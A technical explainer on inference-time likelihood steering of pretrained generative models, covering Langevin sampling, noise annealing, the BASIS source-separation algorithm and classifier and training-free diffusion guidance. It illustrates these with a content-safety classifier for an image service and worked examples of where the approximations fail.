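# Steering pretrained generative models at inference time with likelihood terms

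## Background on scores, likelihoods and Langevin sampling

Likelihood steering controls what a pretrained generative model produces without changing the model. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. Steering adds to each step the gradient of a function that measures how well the unfinished sample meets a condition. In safety work, the condition is a rule about content. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, and much of its theory comes from work on reconstruction problems, such as deblurring a photograph or recovering a medical scan from too few measurements.

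One example is an image service that must not produce sexual images of identifiable people. In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the ban covers not only apps built for this purpose but also systems where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and which lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

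Suppose the service runs on a model that another laboratory trained. The operator has the weights but not the training data or the money to retrain the model. The operator also has a classifier, a separate network that takes a picture and returns the probability that the picture is free of the banned content.

### What the operator could do instead

Retraining is the most thorough option, but this case rules it out. Even where retraining is feasible, it can be awkward. The common method is to collect human ratings, fit a reward model to them and then tune the generator by reinforcement learning. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, call this procedure complex and often unstable. Editing weights takes fewer resources. The operator alters selected parameters so that the network no longer renders a given concept, but the edit can also affect neighbouring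 concepts. A prompt filter checks only the prompt, before generation starts, so it lets through innocent wording that happens to produce an offending image.

The remaining option is rejection, which means generating a complete picture, running the classifier on it and discarding it if it fails. With a well-calibrated classifier, rejection can in principle produce exactly the right distribution. Lai and colleagues consider it rarely practical for high-dimensional data or rare conditions, because the expected number of attempts is one divided by the share that passes. This is less of a problem for a safety rule. If 99 pictures in 100 are harmless, rejection needs very few extra attempts, and it needs many only for prompts where nearly every picture breaks the rule. Steering uses the same classifier earlier, while the picture is still forming, and an operator can run both.

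### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write x for a sample, here the full list of pixel values in one picture, and y for the condition, here "contains none of the banned content". The prior p(x) is the distribution that the pretrained model samples from when nobody adds anything. The likelihood p(y|x) is a function that scores how well x fits y, and in the example the classifier supplies it. The posterior p(x|y) is the prior reweighted by the likelihood. Exact steering would sample from the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the three:

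p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y)

The denominator p(y) is the average of the likelihood over everything the model can produce, and it makes the posterior add up to one.

To illustrate the reweighting, suppose that 1% of the unsteered model's pictures break the rule, and that the classifier gives each of these a 0.05 probability of being clean and every harmless picture a probability of 0.95. The offending share of the posterior is then 0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.05%, which is roughly one picture in 1,900. The satisfaction rate, meaning the share of outputs that meet the constraint, rises from the unsteered model's base rate of 99% to 99.95%. A better sampler would not lower the offending share, because it is a property of the posterior. Only a better classifier, or a likelihood that gives the classifier's verdict more weight, would lower it.

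### Why the two gradients add up

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density with respect to the sample, written ∇ log p(x). It has one entry per pixel and gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest. To get the score of the posterior, take logarithms in Bayes' rule:

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y)

Now differentiate with respect to x. The last term does not contain x, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is

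∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

The posterior score equals the prior score plus the gradient of the log-likelihood. All the methods in this field use this identity or an approximation to it. The pretrained model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second, and the two networks don't need to be trained together. The prior's normalising constant disappears when the gradient is taken, which is one reason Lai and colleagues give for modelling scores instead of densities.

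The sampler uses only the gradient of the log-likelihood, not its value. For a classifier that computes p(y|x) by applying a logistic function to a raw output f(x), this gradient is (1 − p(y|x)) ∇f(x). The factor 1 − p(y|x) is close to one when the classifier's probability of compliance is near zero, and it shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches one. A harmful image that the classifier confidently labels harmless therefore gets almost no correction, unless f is very steep there.

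### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint makes violations less probable, while a hard constraint is a condition that every output must satisfy. A hard constraint can be written as a likelihood by setting p(y|x) to 1 for allowed pictures and 0 for forbidden ones. The logarithm is then zero across the allowed region and minus infinity everywhere else, so there is no slope to follow in either region.

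The usual way out is to soften the condition. Jayaram and Thickstun (2020), in *Source Separation with Deep Generative Priors*, wanted several generated images to add up exactly to a given mixture. They replaced the exact equation g(x) = y, where y is now the given mixture, with a Gaussian of variance γ² around it, which makes the likelihood proportional to exp(−‖y − g(x)‖² / 2γ²). As γ² goes to zero the hard constraint comes back. When g is linear, g(x) = Ax, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

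Aᵀ(y − Ax) / γ²

Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) use this form for noisy linear measurements in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*. It maps the remaining mismatch back to pixels and divides by the variance, γ². The division makes hardness a practical problem because, for any sample that does not match the measurements exactly, the push grows without limit as γ² shrinks, and a sampler with a fixed step size eventually overshoots.

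A classifier with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 gives a soft constraint, as the one picture in 1,900 shows. It is unclear whether a soft constraint would satisfy the European rule. "Reasonable and adequate" measures seem to mean less than a guarantee about every output, but the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft. The Brussels Times gives 8 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

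### The Langevin update

Langevin dynamics turns a score into samples by repeating one small step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η ∇ log p(xₖ) + √(2η) εₖ

Here xₖ is the current sample, η is a small step size and εₖ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance one in every pixel. The score term moves the sample toward higher probability. On its own it would be gradient ascent, which climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. The noise term keeps moving the sample off the peak, so that over a long run it visits each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability. Lai and colleagues show that, in the limit of small steps, √(2η) is the only noise scale that leaves samples from p still distributed as p. More noise would flatten the distribution and less would sharpen it.

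Any nonzero step size leaves some error. How long the process takes depends on the shape of p. The easiest case is a log-density that curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least α. For this case, *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Strasman, 2026) proves that, ignoring step-size error, the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target shrinks by a factor of at least e^(αt) after running time t.

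To steer, put the posterior score where the prior score was:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η [∇ log p(xₖ) + ∇ log p(y|xₖ)] + √(2η) εₖ

With exact scores this is a correct sampler for the posterior, under the same conditions that Langevin dynamics needs for any other distribution.

Distributions of pictures do not meet these favorable conditions. They have many separate peaks, and Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, explain how this can make the sampler inaccurate as well as slow. If two groups of pictures do not overlap and the first has a share π of the total, the log-density inside the first group is log π + log p₁(x). Because log π is constant, it vanishes from the gradient, so the score inside a group carries no information about the group's size. A sampler that cannot cross the gap in reasonable time will therefore get the proportions wrong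 even with perfect scores, as happened in their test on a mixture with shares of one fifth and four fifths.

The same argument applies to a likelihood term, which is a problem for safety. Suppose the likelihood is 0.05 throughout a group of harmful images and 0.95 throughout a group of harmless ones. Its gradient is zero inside both groups, so it does not push a sample that starts in the harmful group out of it, even though the posterior gives that group very little weight.

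### Noise levels and the clean estimate

Blurring the distribution closes the gaps. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every training picture gives x̃ = x + σz, whose density we call p_σ. Strasman works through an example with only two data points, −a and +a. After blurring, the density has two peaks with a dip between them, and for small σ each peak is about ½ exp(a²/2σ²) times as high as the dip. With a = 2, this ratio is about 1,500 at σ = 0.5 and about 4 × 10¹³ at σ = 0.25, where no local sampler will cross the dip in practice. The dip disappears once σ reaches a.

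Heavy blur lets the sampler move easily, but the samples come from the blurred distribution rather than the data. Light blur keeps the samples closer to the data but makes movement difficult. It also makes the score harder to learn, since the regression target grows like 1/σ as σ shrinks. Diffusion models avoid this choice by using a range of blur levels. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the smallest level leaves the data almost unchanged, and the largest makes them practically indistinguishable from pure Gaussian noise. Song and Ermon train one score network for all levels, with σ as an extra input. They sample by starting at the heaviest blur and lowering it in stages, a procedure called noise annealing.

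Nobody knows the true score of p_σ, so the network needs some other training target, and denoising provides one. The developers feed the network a noisy picture and penalise the squared error between its output and the clean original. Many clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one. The output with the smallest expected error is their average, each weighted by its probability given the noisy picture. This average, E[x|x̃], is what the clean estimate stands for, and a trained model approximates it. Tweedie's formula links it to the score:

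E[x|x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

The score of the noisy density p_σ at x̃ is the clean estimate minus x̃, divided by σ². Given a clean picture x, the noisy picture x̃ follows a Gaussian centered on x, with score (x − x̃)/σ². The density p_σ is a mixture of these Gaussians over all clean pictures. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives the average of their scores, weighted by how probable each clean picture is given x̃. Only x varies in that average, so the result is the same expression with x replaced by its mean given x̃, which is the clean estimate. Subtracting x̃ from the output of a good denoising network and dividing by σ² therefore approximates the score.

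In the two-point example, the formula gives a clean estimate of a · tanh(a x̃/σ²). When x̃ is large and positive, the estimate is close to +a, but at x̃ = 0 it is 0, a value that never occurs in the data. At high noise, clean estimates of images are similarly smooth averages that resemble no single training image. A classifier applied to such an average is working off-distribution, meaning on input unlike its training data.

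The same scheme works for flow models, which learn a velocity along a straight-line mix of data and noise. When the noise is Gaussian, the velocity and the score are linearly related, so a likelihood gradient can be applied through either.

Bayes' rule holds at every noise level, so the posterior score at level σ is again a sum, ∇ log p_σ(x̃) + ∇ log p_σ(y|x̃). The score network gives the first term. The second is the gradient of the log of the noisy likelihood, which is the probability that a partly noised sample will end as a clean sample meeting the condition. The operator's classifier does not compute this likelihood because it was trained on clean images. Xun and colleagues identify the second term as the main difficulty in using diffusion models for posterior sampling.

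## How noise-annealed Langevin sampling combines a prior with a likelihood

Song and Ermon introduced noise-annealed Langevin sampling in 2019 as a way to sample from a prior alone. In 2020, Jayaram and Thickstun added a likelihood gradient to the same sampling loop. Their algorithm, BASIS, separates two overlaid images.

### Lowering the noise in stages

Song and Ermon tested plain Langevin sampling on a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, centered at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), with weights of one fifth and four fifths. Each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, and the centers are about 14 units apart. Samples could not cross the gap, so the proportion that ended up in each Gaussian was wrong.

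The annealed version used ten noise levels, from 10 down to 0.1. At the first level, the noise exceeds half the distance between the centers, so the distribution is a single hump and samples move freely across it. As the noise falls, the hump splits into two modes and each sample settles into one of them.

Each mode gets the right share of samples because blurring spreads a mode out without changing its total probability. The smaller mode has one fifth of the samples at noise level 10 and still has one fifth at level 0.1, so no samples need to cross between modes late in the run, when crossing has become impossible.

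At each level, the sampler takes a fixed number of Langevin steps. Its final samples become the starting points for the next level, as the follow-up paper *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) describes. The step size η is proportional to σ². Song and Ermon chose this rule because they found that a trained score has a typical length proportional to 1/σ. The score therefore moves the sample by an amount proportional to η/σ, while the injected noise moves it by an amount proportional to √η. Their ratio, √η/σ, stays the same at every level only if η is proportional to σ².

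For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, "Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution" used ten noise levels from 1.0 to 0.01, with 100 Langevin steps at each. Plain Langevin sampling with a single noise level of 0.01 produced no reasonable images. It has trouble crossing the gaps between modes, and its scores are unreliable around a random starting point because a network trained only on images with little added noise has almost no training data there.

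The first noise level has to be high enough. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) find in *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics* that annealing with bounded noise levels helps only a little, and that a much larger starting noise lets the sampler reach more modes. By this standard, a starting level of 1.0 is low for photographs. Two 32 × 32 color pictures that differ by 0.3 in each of their 3,072 values are about 17 units apart, so noise at level 1.0 would not blur them together if no other pictures lay in between. Real data sets do contain such pictures, which may be why 1.0 works as well as it does.

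### The BASIS algorithm

Suppose that someone overlays two photographs and keeps only the result, y. The task is to recover the originals, x₁ and x₂. The mixture constraint is

y = g(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where the weights are known, for example one half each. Countless pairs of images satisfy this equation, and nearly all of them look like nothing in particular. The prior is there to pick out pairs in which both images look like photographs. BASIS treats the two images as independent, so the prior is p(x₁)p(x₂), and each factor comes from a generative model trained on ordinary pictures. Neither model needs to see a mixture during training.

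The likelihood is the Gaussian of variance γ² from the previous section. With the sign of one term corrected, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fill x₁ and x₂ with random noise.
2. Take the highest noise level σ. Set γ = σ and η = 0.2σ².
3. Take a Langevin step under the blurred prior: uₖ = xₖ + η ∇ log p_σ(xₖ) + √(2η) εₖ for each image k.
4. Correct the result toward the mixture: the new xₖ is uₖ + (η/γ²) αₖ (y − g(x)).
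5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run 100 times.
6. Move to the next noise level, reset γ and η, and continue from the current images.

The ten noise levels σ fall from 1.0 to 0.01, each about 0.6 times the one before, and sampling takes 1,000 steps in all. The step size η is always 0.2σ², so it falls from 0.2 at the first level to 0.00002 at the last.

Because the step size is always 0.2σ², Tweedie's formula implies that a step along the blurred prior's score moves the image 20% of the way to the clean estimate at every noise level. The likelihood correction is likewise always 0.2αₖ times the mismatch. If there are two weights αₖ, each equal to one half, the correction by itself removes a tenth of the mismatch per step. Only the injected noise scales with the noise level, with a standard deviation of about 0.63σ.

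The same ratio prevents overshooting as γ falls, because the step size shrinks as fast as the likelihood gradient grows. The soft constraint can therefore tighten without making the sampler unstable. At the first level γ is as large as the range of pixel values, so the mixture constrains the images only loosely. At the last level the constraint is tight but still allows errors of about 0.01 per pixel, or two to three steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness values.

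### The sign of the likelihood gradient

In the paper the correction in step 4 has the wrong sign. To derive the right one, start from the log-likelihood:

log p(y|x) = −‖y − g(x)‖² / 2γ² + constant

Raising xₖ by a small amount raises g(x) by αₖ times that amount and lowers y − g(x) by the same. The chain rule therefore gives two minus signs, one from the front of the expression and one from inside the square, and they cancel:

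∇ₓₖ log p(y|x) = αₖ (y − g(x)) / γ²

If the mixture has brightness 1 at a pixel where the current images add up to 0.6, this gradient is positive and makes both images brighter there. The published update instead adds the gradient of +‖y − g(x)‖² / 2γ², and the last line of the published algorithm subtracts the correction. Either step would make the images darker. A sampler that followed either literally would target the prior divided by the likelihood, which favors pairs that do not add up to the mixture. The reported reconstructions are too accurate for that, so the experiments almost certainly used the right sign.

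At least one other paper repeats the error. *Problems using deep generative models for probabilistic audio source separation* (Frank and Ilse, 2020) has it in both the formula and the algorithm. *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics* (Jayaram and Thickstun, 2021) correctly adds the gradient of the log-likelihood.

### Results on digits and photographs

Jayaram and Thickstun tested BASIS on mixtures of any two handwritten digits from MNIST. They measured how closely the separated images matched the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels. With Song and Ermon's score network (NCSN) as the prior, BASIS reached 29.3 dB, compared with 14.9 dB for returning the mixture itself as both answers. The difference corresponds to a squared error nearly 28 times smaller.

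CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, is harder. The evaluation covered 25,000 separations and scored realism in two ways. The Inception Score uses an image classifier to rate how recognizable and varied the outputs are, and higher is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the outputs with those of real pictures, and lower is better. The table also includes NES, an earlier separation method, and the 2021 method with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, as its prior.

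| Method | Animal + machine: Inception Score | Animal + machine: FID | Any two pictures: Inception Score | Any two pictures: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 5.29 | 51.39 | – | – |
| BASIS with Glow | 5.74 | 40.21 | 6.10 | 37.09 |
| PixelCNN++ prior | 5.86 | 40.66 | 6.14 | 37.89 |
| Mixture returned twice | 6.14 | 39.49 | 7.18 | 28.02 |
| BASIS with NCSN | 7.83 | 29.92 | 8.29 | 22.12 |

BASIS with NCSN as the prior clearly scores best. With Glow, an invertible network, as the prior, BASIS scores worse than the trivial method of returning the mixture twice. The likelihood is the same exact equation in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior. These scores measure only whether the outputs as a group look like CIFAR-10 pictures. An output could look realistic and still be the wrong picture, so the MNIST figures are better evidence that the separation works.

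Jayaram and Thickstun also removed the noise injected in step 3, which turns the sampler into gradient ascent on the blurred posterior. They show example images of the results. Lowering the blur still leads the images to a plausible region, but they then get stuck in poor solutions, which Langevin noise lets them escape.

### Extension to autoregressive models

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one value at a time, each conditioned on the values before it. Many strong audio models were autoregressive, so audio was an obvious application for BASIS, but the first attempt failed. Frank and Ilse trained a separate prior for each kind of sound, first on four artificial waveforms and then on the bass, drums, vocals and remaining instruments of real songs. Separation requires, for example, a drum prior that gives vocals a low probability, but on real songs none of their priors distinguished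 between the sources.

On the artificial waveforms, one of the two model types could tell the sources apart, but its probability peaks were so narrow that the sampler still failed. Blurring widened the peaks, but the model could then no longer tell the sources apart. At a noise level of 0.359, the priors for sine and sawtooth waves assigned pure noise about the same probability as real waves. Each prior was trained only on its own source, so every other source was outside its training distribution. The sign error in the printed update does not affect these measurements, but it might have affected the failed separation runs if the code followed that update.

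Jayaram and Thickstun took up the problem again in 2021. Many autoregressive models of sound choose each value from a list, typically 256 loudness levels. A distribution on a list has no gradient, so Langevin sampling cannot use it directly. Their method makes it smooth in two steps:

- They fine-tune the pretrained model to predict the next clean value from a noisy history, with one copy of the model for each noise level.
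- They replace each possible value eⱼ by a narrow Gaussian centered on it, weighted by the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to eⱼ.

The result is a mixture of 256 Gaussians for each position, whose gradient can be computed exactly. The product of these mixtures over all positions is the blurred prior, and the rest of the algorithm is the same as before. Each step updates all positions together, so the likelihood can involve any part of the sequence. An ordinary autoregressive sampler can easily continue a recording but has no simple way to fill in its beginning.

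On mixtures of speech and piano, this approach scored 17.07 dB on a standard measure of separation quality, close to Conv-TasNet's 17.48 and above Demucs's 14.18. Both are specialized systems trained on 10,000 such mixtures. Speech and piano are probably easier to tell apart than the parts of a pop song, so this result does not contradict Frank and Ilse's. Results were mixed for restoring recordings with missing samples. With one sample in 16 left, the method scored 14.23 dB on piano, about twice the 7.09 dB of simple curve fitting. On speech, it did slightly worse than curve fitting at every ratio of missing samples tested.

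Sampling was slow. For conditional tasks on CIFAR-10, Jayaram and Thickstun needed 19 noise levels with 300 steps each, almost six times as many steps as BASIS, and a smaller step size. A batch of 16 images took about an hour on one graphics card. For generation without a condition, accurate samples needed 200,000 successive calls to the model, compared with 3,072 for the ordinary sampler. The method also requires values that lie on a number line, such as loudness or brightness, which rules out words. Jayaram and Thickstun left fully discrete models to future work.

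They also approximate the likelihood of a noisy sample x̃. The exact likelihood averages p(y|x) over all clean samples x that could have produced x̃, weighted by how probable each one is given x̃. They replace these weights with a Gaussian centered on x̃. For a linear constraint y = Ax, the resulting likelihood is a Gaussian centered on Ax̃ with covariance σ²AAᵀ. But the true weights match this Gaussian only if the prior is flat, meaning that no clean sample is more probable than any other, and generative models are useful as priors because they are not flat. For a classifier, they suggest fine-tuning on noisy inputs, which avoids the approximation but requires training data.

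### A worked example with two modes

A one-dimensional example shows how such shortcuts affect the proportions. The prior has two equally probable narrow modes at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.1. An instrument measures x with noise of variance 1 and returns y = 1. The observation is one unit from the right mode and three from the left.

Within each mode, the observation has variance 1 + 0.01, the measurement noise plus the mode's own spread. The odds in favor of the right mode are therefore

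exp((3² − 1²) / (2 × 1.01)) = exp(3.96) ≈ 52

and its share of the posterior is 52/53, or about 98%.

Blurring the prior with noise level σ gives each mode variance 0.01 + σ². If the unchanged likelihood is applied to the noisy sample, the odds become exp(8 / (2 × (1.01 + σ²))). The right mode's share drops to 88% at σ = 1 and 96% at σ = 0.5, because the likelihood compares the observation with the noisy sample instead of the clean one behind it. At σ = 1, a noisy sample at −1 is two units from the observation, but the clean sample behind it has a 98% chance of being near −2, which is three units away. The likelihood therefore penalizes the noisy sample too little.

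Some methods also widen the likelihood at high noise, as BASIS does with γ. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Score-Based Generative Priors learned from Noisy Data*, Aali, Arvinte and colleagues (2023) set the likelihood's variance to the measurement variance plus σ², and they stress that their algorithm only approximates posterior sampling. In the example, widening the likelihood makes the early proportions worse. The table gives the right mode's share under each version. The last column is a rough estimate of how many Langevin steps of size 0.2σ² a sample needs to move from the left mode to the right one when the likelihood stays fixed.

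| Noise level σ | Fixed likelihood | Widened likelihood | Exact noisy likelihood | Steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.0% | 79.1% | 98.1% | no dip to cross |
| 0.5 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 98.1% | several hundred |
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.1% | billions |

All three versions put 98.1% of the probability in the right mode when the noise reaches zero, but a sampler matches that only if enough samples change modes while the noise is still high. With a fixed likelihood, about a tenth of the samples must still move from the left mode to the right after level 1.0, and they can do so only while σ is around 0.5 or higher. A schedule that drops quickly from 1.0 to 0.25 therefore leaves the proportions at roughly 88 to 12. If the left mode stood for banned pictures, the sampler would produce about six times as many of them as it would if it sampled the posterior correctly, even with a perfect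 prior score and a perfect likelihood for clean samples.

Neither Song and Ermon's unconditional test nor the one-dimensional experiments in *Forward-KL Convergence of Time-Inhomogeneous Langevin Diffusions* (Habring and Zach, 2026) had this problem, because blurring alone leaves the shares unchanged. Habring and Zach sampled from a mixture with modes at −2, 0 and 2 and found that blurring still gave a clear benefit when the noise fell quickly. They also prove that combining a blurred prior with a fixed Gaussian likelihood reaches the right posterior, given smoothness conditions and unlimited steps. They recommend a compromise between staying at high noise, where samples mix fast, and leaving it soon, because only the last level has the right target. In the example, extra steps help most around σ = 0.5, where the shares are nearly right and samples can still cross between modes.

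Another approach is to avoid noisy samples altogether. *Posterior sampling via Langevin dynamics based on generative priors* (Purohit, Repasky and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator that turns a noise vector z into a clean picture in one or a few passes. It runs Langevin dynamics on z and applies the likelihood to the finished picture, so it needs no approximation for noisy inputs. In the two-mode example, the gap between −2 and 2 shrinks to a thin strip around z = 0, because almost no noise vectors produce values in that gap. However, the generator's output changes very steeply in that strip, so the sampler needs small steps. Each step also requires a gradient through the whole generator, which Purohit and colleagues identify as the method's main computational burden.

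## How guidance works in diffusion models

Annealed Langevin sampling takes a hundred or more steps at each noise level. A diffusion sampler usually takes one step and then moves to the next, slightly lower level. Going from noise level σ to σ′, the guided step is

x̃′ = x̃ + b² [∇ log p_σ(x̃) + ∇ log p_σ(y|x̃)] + (σ′/σ) b ε, with b² = σ² − σ′²

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the second gradient, this is ordinary generation. Guidance means adding that gradient or an estimate of it. The step is correct only if x̃ already follows the posterior blurred to level σ, so an error made at high noise carries over to every later level. Annealed Langevin sampling can in principle repair such errors with a long run at the last level, but a diffusion sampler has no such run.

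### The noisy likelihood

The noisy likelihood averages the classifier's output over the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy picture x̃:

p_σ(y|x̃) = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x̃) dx

Suppose the clean picture behind x̃ has a 70% chance of being harmless and a 30% chance of breaking the rule. If the classifier returns 0.95 for a harmless picture and 0.05 for one that breaks the rule, the noisy likelihood is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

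Averaging also gives hard constraints a gradient, which they lack on clean samples. The noisy likelihood of a hard constraint is the probability that the sample ends in the allowed region. This probability changes smoothly with x̃ at any noise level above zero, and the exact correction uses its gradient.

The average is hard to compute because it is an integral over every clean image that could have produced the noisy one. Lawry Aguila, Zemlyanker and colleagues (2025) call this integral intractable in *Deep Generative Priors for 3D Brain Analysis*. Estimating it by simulation is too slow because, as *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out, even one clean sample requires a complete run of the sampler. A 250-step sampler that averaged over ten such runs at every step would need more than 300,000 network evaluations instead of 250.

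### Training a classifier on noisy pictures

The most direct solution is to learn the noisy likelihood. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) trained a classifier on pictures with the same noise that the diffusion model uses. The classifier takes a noisy picture and its noise level, and learns to predict the label of the clean original. The usual training loss is lowest when the classifier outputs the probability of the label given the noisy picture, which is the noisy likelihood.

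The unguided sampler draws the next sample x from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Conditioning on y multiplies this Gaussian by the classifier's output for y. Near μ, the logarithm of that output is roughly linear in x, with gradient g. Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(gᵀx) shifts its mean by Σg and leaves its covariance unchanged, so the guided sampler draws from a Gaussian with mean μ + Σg and covariance Σ. The linear approximation is good when the steps are small.

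Sampling this way takes little extra compute, since each step adds one forward and one backward pass through the classifier and no backward pass through the generator. Most of the effort goes into training the classifier, which requires labeled pictures similar to the generator's outputs. An operator without such data could generate pictures, score them with the clean classifier, add noise, and train a second network to predict the score from the noisy version. Under squared error, the best prediction is exactly the average in the integral above. However, the second network would reproduce the clean classifier's mistakes, and if only 1% of outputs break the rule, the operator would need 100,000 pictures to get about 1,000 that break it.

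### Applying a clean classifier to the clean estimate

Training-free guidance does without the second network. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, replace the average of the likelihood with the likelihood of the average:

p_σ(y|x̃) ≈ p(y|x̂), where x̂ = E[x|x̃]

Tweedie's formula gives the clean estimate x̂ from a single evaluation of the diffusion network. The method, usually known as DPS, then needs the gradient with respect to x̃. By the chain rule, this is

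∇ log p(y|x̂(x̃)) = (1/σ²) Cov[x|x̃] ∇_x̂ log p(y|x̂)

*TFG*, by Ye, Lin and colleagues, derives the covariance factor and explains its effect. If two pixels tend to vary together among the clean pictures that could have produced x̃, a push on one also moves the other. A push in a direction along which those pictures do not vary has no effect. For a 256 × 256 color picture, the covariance matrix has almost 39 billion entries, so no program stores it. Backpropagation through the diffusion network computes the product of the matrix and the push directly, but it adds considerable time and memory to each step.

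Universal Guidance extends this scheme to any differentiable loss. De Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* to steer MatterGen, a pretrained generator of crystal structures, toward targets such as a given volume per atom. The algorithm's "forward guidance" is the DPS gradient with the loss in place of the negative log-likelihood. They note that forward guidance alone does not give reasonable results, so the algorithm adds "backward guidance", which runs gradient descent on the clean estimate. By Tweedie's formula, changing the estimate by Δ means adding Δ/σ² to the score, with no backward pass through the generator. The algorithm also uses recurrence, which means that after each step it adds noise to return to the previous level and repeats the step.

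Ye and colleagues prove that DPS, Universal Guidance and three other methods are special cases of one algorithm, TFG. Of the other three, LGD averages the likelihood over a Gaussian around the clean estimate x̂, FreeDoM adds recurrence to DPS, and MPGD skips the backward pass through the diffusion model by taking the gradient with respect to x̂ alone. They generated images of specific classes and checked the results with a separate classifier. None of the runs in the table used recurrence.

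| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGD | 32.2% | 102 | 11.5% |
| FreeDoM | 34.8% | 135 | 19.7% |
| MPGD | 38.0% | 88.3 | 6.8% |
| Universal Guidance | 45.9% | 94.2 | 25.5% |
| DPS | 50.1% | 172 | 38.8% |
| TFG | 52.0% | 91.7 | 40.9% |

A classifier trained on noisy images reaches 85% on the CIFAR-10 task. With four rounds of recurrence per noise level, TFG rises to 77.1% and its FID improves to 73.9, but it needs about four times as much computation. Without recurrence, FreeDoM and DPS use the same formula, so the 15-point gap between them presumably comes from how strongly each applies guidance at each noise level. These settings matter about as much as the choice of method.

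LGD's Gaussian should in theory estimate the average better than a single point does. In a separate test of this smoothing, accuracy was 65.8% with one random draw from the Gaussian and 64.9% with four. Ye and colleagues conclude that a precise average is not essential and that the benefit comes from the added noise itself.

The clean estimate is another source of error. Many diffusion networks predict the noise and subtract it to estimate the clean picture, x̂ = x̃ − σε̂. At σ = 10, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 1 in the clean estimate. Lee and Lee (2026) find in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* that guided samples stay realistic most reliably when the network predicts the clean picture directly. They also argue that guidance must start at the earliest, noisiest steps to be effective, whereas de Lambilly and colleagues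 suggest switching it off for the first tenth of the run if the estimates there are poor. A better network makes early guidance safer, but even a perfect network's estimate is an average of the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one.

### When the average misleads

The prior with two narrow modes at −2 and 2 shows how far off the approximation can be. Nearly every clean sample satisfies the constraint that the distance from 0 is at least 1, because the forbidden zone starts ten standard deviations from either mode. The true noisy likelihood is therefore practically 1 everywhere, and a correct sampler would not steer. But for a noisy sample at x̃ = 0, the clean estimate is 0, which violates the constraint. With a smooth version of the constraint, DPS pushes samples outward on both sides of the midpoint.

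This affects many samples at high noise. At σ = 4, the clean estimate appears to break the constraint for about 67% of samples from the blurred prior. The share falls to 27% at σ = 2, 3% at σ = 1 and less than 0.01% at σ = 0.5. With two equal modes, the unnecessary push is symmetric and leaves the proportions unchanged. If the modes had shares of one fifth and four fifths, the push would move more samples toward the larger mode and leave the smaller one with less than a fifth, even though both modes meet the constraint.

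The opposite constraint, that samples must stay within a distance of 1 from 0, is more worrying for safety. The clean estimate at x̃ = 0 now satisfies the constraint, although nearly every clean sample that could have produced x̃ = 0 violates it. In the same way, a noisy picture might still turn into any of several banned pictures whose average is a harmless blur. Guidance would have little effect until the noise had fallen enough for the estimate to resemble one of them, and by then the composition may already be fixed.

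A clean estimate can also satisfy a condition by averaging good and bad outcomes. In the earlier measurement example, where the measurement was y = 1, the DPS gradient is zero when the clean estimate is exactly 1, because the estimate fits the measurement perfectly. But under this prior, an estimate of 1 means a 75% chance of the right mode and a 25% chance of the left, and the exact gradient still pushes to the right.

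Chung and colleagues call the difference between the average likelihood and the likelihood at the average the Jensen gap. Their bound on it grows with the average distance between the clean samples and the clean estimate. The gap is zero if the likelihood is linear in x, or if only one clean sample could have produced x̃. Neither condition holds for a content classifier at high noise.

Another problem is that the classifier's gradient is unstable when the clean estimate is off-distribution, as Ye and colleagues point out. *Understanding and Improving Training-Free Loss-Based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen et al., 2024) shows theoretically that training-free guidance is more prone to misaligned gradients and converges more slowly than classifier guidance.

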